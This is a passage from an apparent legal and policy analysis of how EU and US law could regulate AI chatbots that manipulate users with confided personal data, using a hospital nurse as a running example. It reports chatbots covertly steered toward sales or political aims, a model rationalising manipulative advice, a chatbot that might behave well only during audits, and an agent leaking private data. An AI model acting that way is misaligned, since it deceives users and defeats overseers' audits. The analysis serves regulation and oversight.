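The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms in the EU from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, and from using profiling to target advertisements at children. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. Instagram is one, so the ban on using sensitive data applies if Meta uses a conversation about burnout to choose an advertisement for the nurse's Instagram feed. A private chat normally reaches only one person, not the public. If a stand-alone chatbot recommends sleeping tablets because of the nurse's insomnia, the GDPR still applies, but the DSA's advertising rules probably do not, even if the manufacturer paid for the recommendation.

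The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, is broader. It can cover a message in any medium that is sent for a political actor or designed to influence a vote or a law, so it would probably cover a party that paid for a chatbot to argue its case. Targeting such messages online requires the voter's separate, explicit consent, and profiling with sensitive data is banned even with consent. Lin and colleagues told their Polish chatbot which candidate each person preferred, which is sensitive data because it reveals a political opinion. A campaign that did the same would probably break the law.

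The regulation might also cover a company that secretly told its assistant to argue against universal basic income, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment, because the company would be trying to influence legislation. But it probably would not apply if a model acquired a political slant in training and nobody designed it to sway anyone.

#### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to fill some of these gaps. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so it is not yet law. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force. It would let the Commission itself investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

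The DSA bans manipulative interfaces and advertising based on sensitive data, but only on online platforms. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend similar bans to every business with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The bans would then cover a stand-alone chatbot that sells things, although it is less clear whether "designing or operating an interface" includes each sentence that a model writes. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect people well enough when AI agents are involved.

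The Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out. The proposal's narrower ban might therefore not cover a loan advertisement based on the nurse's divorce, because divorce is not sensitive data. The general rules on unfair practices might still prohibit the advertisement, since the proposal defines vulnerability to include a misfortune grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement.

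Another clause bans harmful personalised prices where a business knows "with reasonable certainty" that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The business does not have to collect more data to find out. A shop can plausibly say it did not know about a customer's troubles, but a company whose chatbot has saved a note about those troubles would find that harder to claim. The draft does not settle whether a note that no employee has read counts as knowledge.

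None of these rules would help with the Saturday shift, because EU consumer law protects people acting outside their trade or profession, and the nurse is deciding whether to work. A chatbot could break consumer law by pressing the nurse to take out a loan, but it could press the nurse to work the shift instead without breaking it.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR or of Article 5. Its main federal tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A chatbot that presents a paid loan recommendation as neutral advice could easily be deceptive under this test. A small label may not prevent the deception. In *Ads that Talk Back*, half of the people whose chatbot displayed a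 "Sponsored" link did not notice it.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Manipulation that costs a million people $20 each could therefore be illegal in the United States, even though the AI Act would probably not cover it.

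In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm, and how they use or share what people tell the chatbots. The FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

#### State laws

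California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

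The first version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more engagement. This might have covered companion apps that try to keep users from leaving by hinting that they have more to say, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The final law also exempts chatbots that a business uses only for its own operations or for customer service, so a hospital's staffing assistant would probably be exempt even if a nurse confided in it.

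Loomba and Leong note that California's privacy law, the CCPA, treats inferences as personal information if a business uses them to profile someone, and that it includes a right to correct errors. The law also protects employees, but it does not apply to most non-profit organisations, including many hospitals.

#### Investigations

State attorneys general have been more active than the federal government. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* reports that Texas began investigating Meta and Character.AI in 2025 over chatbots that posed as therapists. The Texas Attorney General's office alleged that users often received generic replies "engineered to align with harvested personal data". This comes close to alleging personalised manipulation, but it is not a finding.

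In June 2026, a coalition of states began investigating OpenAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

According to MadRobot, Montana's attorney general announced the newest investigation, a multi-state one into Meta's AI agent Muse, on 23 November 2026 and demanded documents from Meta. Meta employees had worried that Muse was mixing up different people's conversations and exposing private data because of its unprompted actions, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). The demand covers Meta's use of Muse data and any profile that Muse creates "for every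 person in the user's life", which could include people who have never used Muse, such as a nurse whose sister mentioned her divorce to it. Meta had 30 days to respond, so its answer was not yet due in early December.

The allegations published so far are about profiles and leaks, not persuasion. But the documents could show what the profiles are for, which no outside test of Muse could establish.

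China's internet regulator has addressed manipulation more directly. Its December 2025 draft rules for humanlike AI services barred providers from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions and from obstructing users who want to leave.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers learn people's secrets and may not use those secrets against them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that online companies that collect people's confidences should have similar obligations. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a *duty of loyalty* that would forbid companies from using people's data, or designing their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

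Such a duty would apply to the chatbot's goal, which most current laws regulate only indirectly. The nurse's chatbot could mention the burnout as a reason to rest, or the debts as a reason to take a well-paid shift, but it could not choose between them according to what the hospital needed. The duty would also cover harms too small for the AI Act to cover, and manipulation that uses no personal data.

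Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected that a company that earns its money from advertising already has duties to its shareholders that conflict with loyalty to users. The conflict is sharper in the nurse's case, because the hospital pays for the chatbot. A law could require the hospital to present the chatbot either as the hospital's representative, which may promote shifts but may not invite the nurse to confide in it, or as the nurse's adviser, which may hear confidences but may not promote shifts. Lawyers face a similar choice when two clients have opposing interests.

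"Best interests" are also hard to define. Whether the nurse should take the shift depends on how much the nurse values money and sleep, and a company could defend almost any advice as being for the nurse's good. The model trained by Williams and colleagues defended its advice this way in its written reasoning. A workable duty would probably need to start with clear conflicts of interest, such as advice that changes when someone pays for it.

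### A ban on persuading with confidences

A narrower law could forbid companies from using what people confide in a chatbot to promote anything that benefits the company or its customers. Regulators could enforce it without deciding what is good for the user. They would only need to show that the company had stored something the user confided and that this had affected a sales message.

The ban would matter mainly for personal decisions, because personal data added so little to political persuasion in the large British study. It would not stop a company from sending every nurse the same appeal to guilt.

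Such a ban need not make chatbots less useful if it covers only promotion. The chatbot could still use what it knows about the nurse's insomnia to advise against night work, because the hospital gains nothing from that advice. Cases are more difficult when honest advice would also make the company money, for instance when the nurse would benefit from a product it sells. A law could allow the chatbot to recommend the product if the nurse had asked for a recommendation and the company disclosed its interest.

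In the United States, the ban would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Vermont once prohibited the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctors' consent. Drug companies had been using the records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law, largely because it singled out marketing while allowing other uses of the same records. A ban on using people's confidences to persuade them looks similar enough to face the same objection.

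The ban's defenders have two good replies. The first is that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, so a legislature could safely ban paid advice presented as neutral. The second is that the nurse confided in the chatbot, while the doctors in Vermont had not confided in the drug companies, so the ban is more like a professional's duty of confidentiality. Courts have also not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did at that early stage of the case. Laws against political persuasion would be much harder to defend than laws against hidden selling, because political speech has the strongest protection.

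### Proving harm to one person

Suppose 30% of people choose a bad phone contract when a chatbot gives neutral advice and 36% do so when it manipulates them. If the manipulation never puts anyone off the bad contract, it changed the decision of 6 people in every 100. But 36 of the 100 chose the contract, and nobody can tell which 6 would have refused it otherwise. For any one of the 36, the probability that the manipulation made the difference is

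$$\frac{0.36 - 0.30}{0.36} \approx 17\%$$

Someone who sues for damages usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. The probability that manipulation caused a particular customer's bad choice exceeds 50% only if manipulation more than doubles the share of people who choose badly. Few of the effects measured so far are that large. Individual lawsuits would therefore fail even if the company had certainly harmed 6% of its customers.

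Regulators can avoid this problem where the law requires them to show only that a practice is likely to affect decisions, as EU consumer law does. They could test that with an experiment on a few thousand people. Legislators could also set a fixed penalty for each violation, or make the company prove that its hidden instructions caused no harm. Requiring that proof would be risky for small companies, which can't easily run such experiments.

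### Enforcing the law in private chats

Regulators can demand a company's records, although Lachman calls personalised persuasion "impossible to police". The most useful record may be the hidden instructions given to the chatbot, because a hospital, for example, would probably use the same ones for every nurse. An instruction to conceal a sales goal would be stronger evidence than thousands of ambiguous replies, and a regulator could read it without opening any private chats.

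If a chatbot learned to manipulate from user ratings, no such document would exist, so auditors would have to test the model. They could create accounts with invented histories that differ in one private detail, such as a recent divorce, and compare the advice each account receives. A company that recognised the accounts could make its chatbot behave well during the test, so auditors would also need totals from real use, like the hospital-wide figures described earlier.

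The DSA already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A similar right to chatbot data could cover instructions, the rewards used in training and totals of this kind. Chat histories are more sensitive than public posts and harder to anonymise. For example, a nurse's account of a divorce may identify the nurse even without a name. Researchers could still study chat histories by sending their analysis to the company's servers and receiving only the totals, or by asking users to donate their histories, as Dash and colleagues did.

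The AI Act also gives anyone affected by a suspected violation the right to complain to a regulator, but the nurse would first have to suspect that the advice was not neutral.
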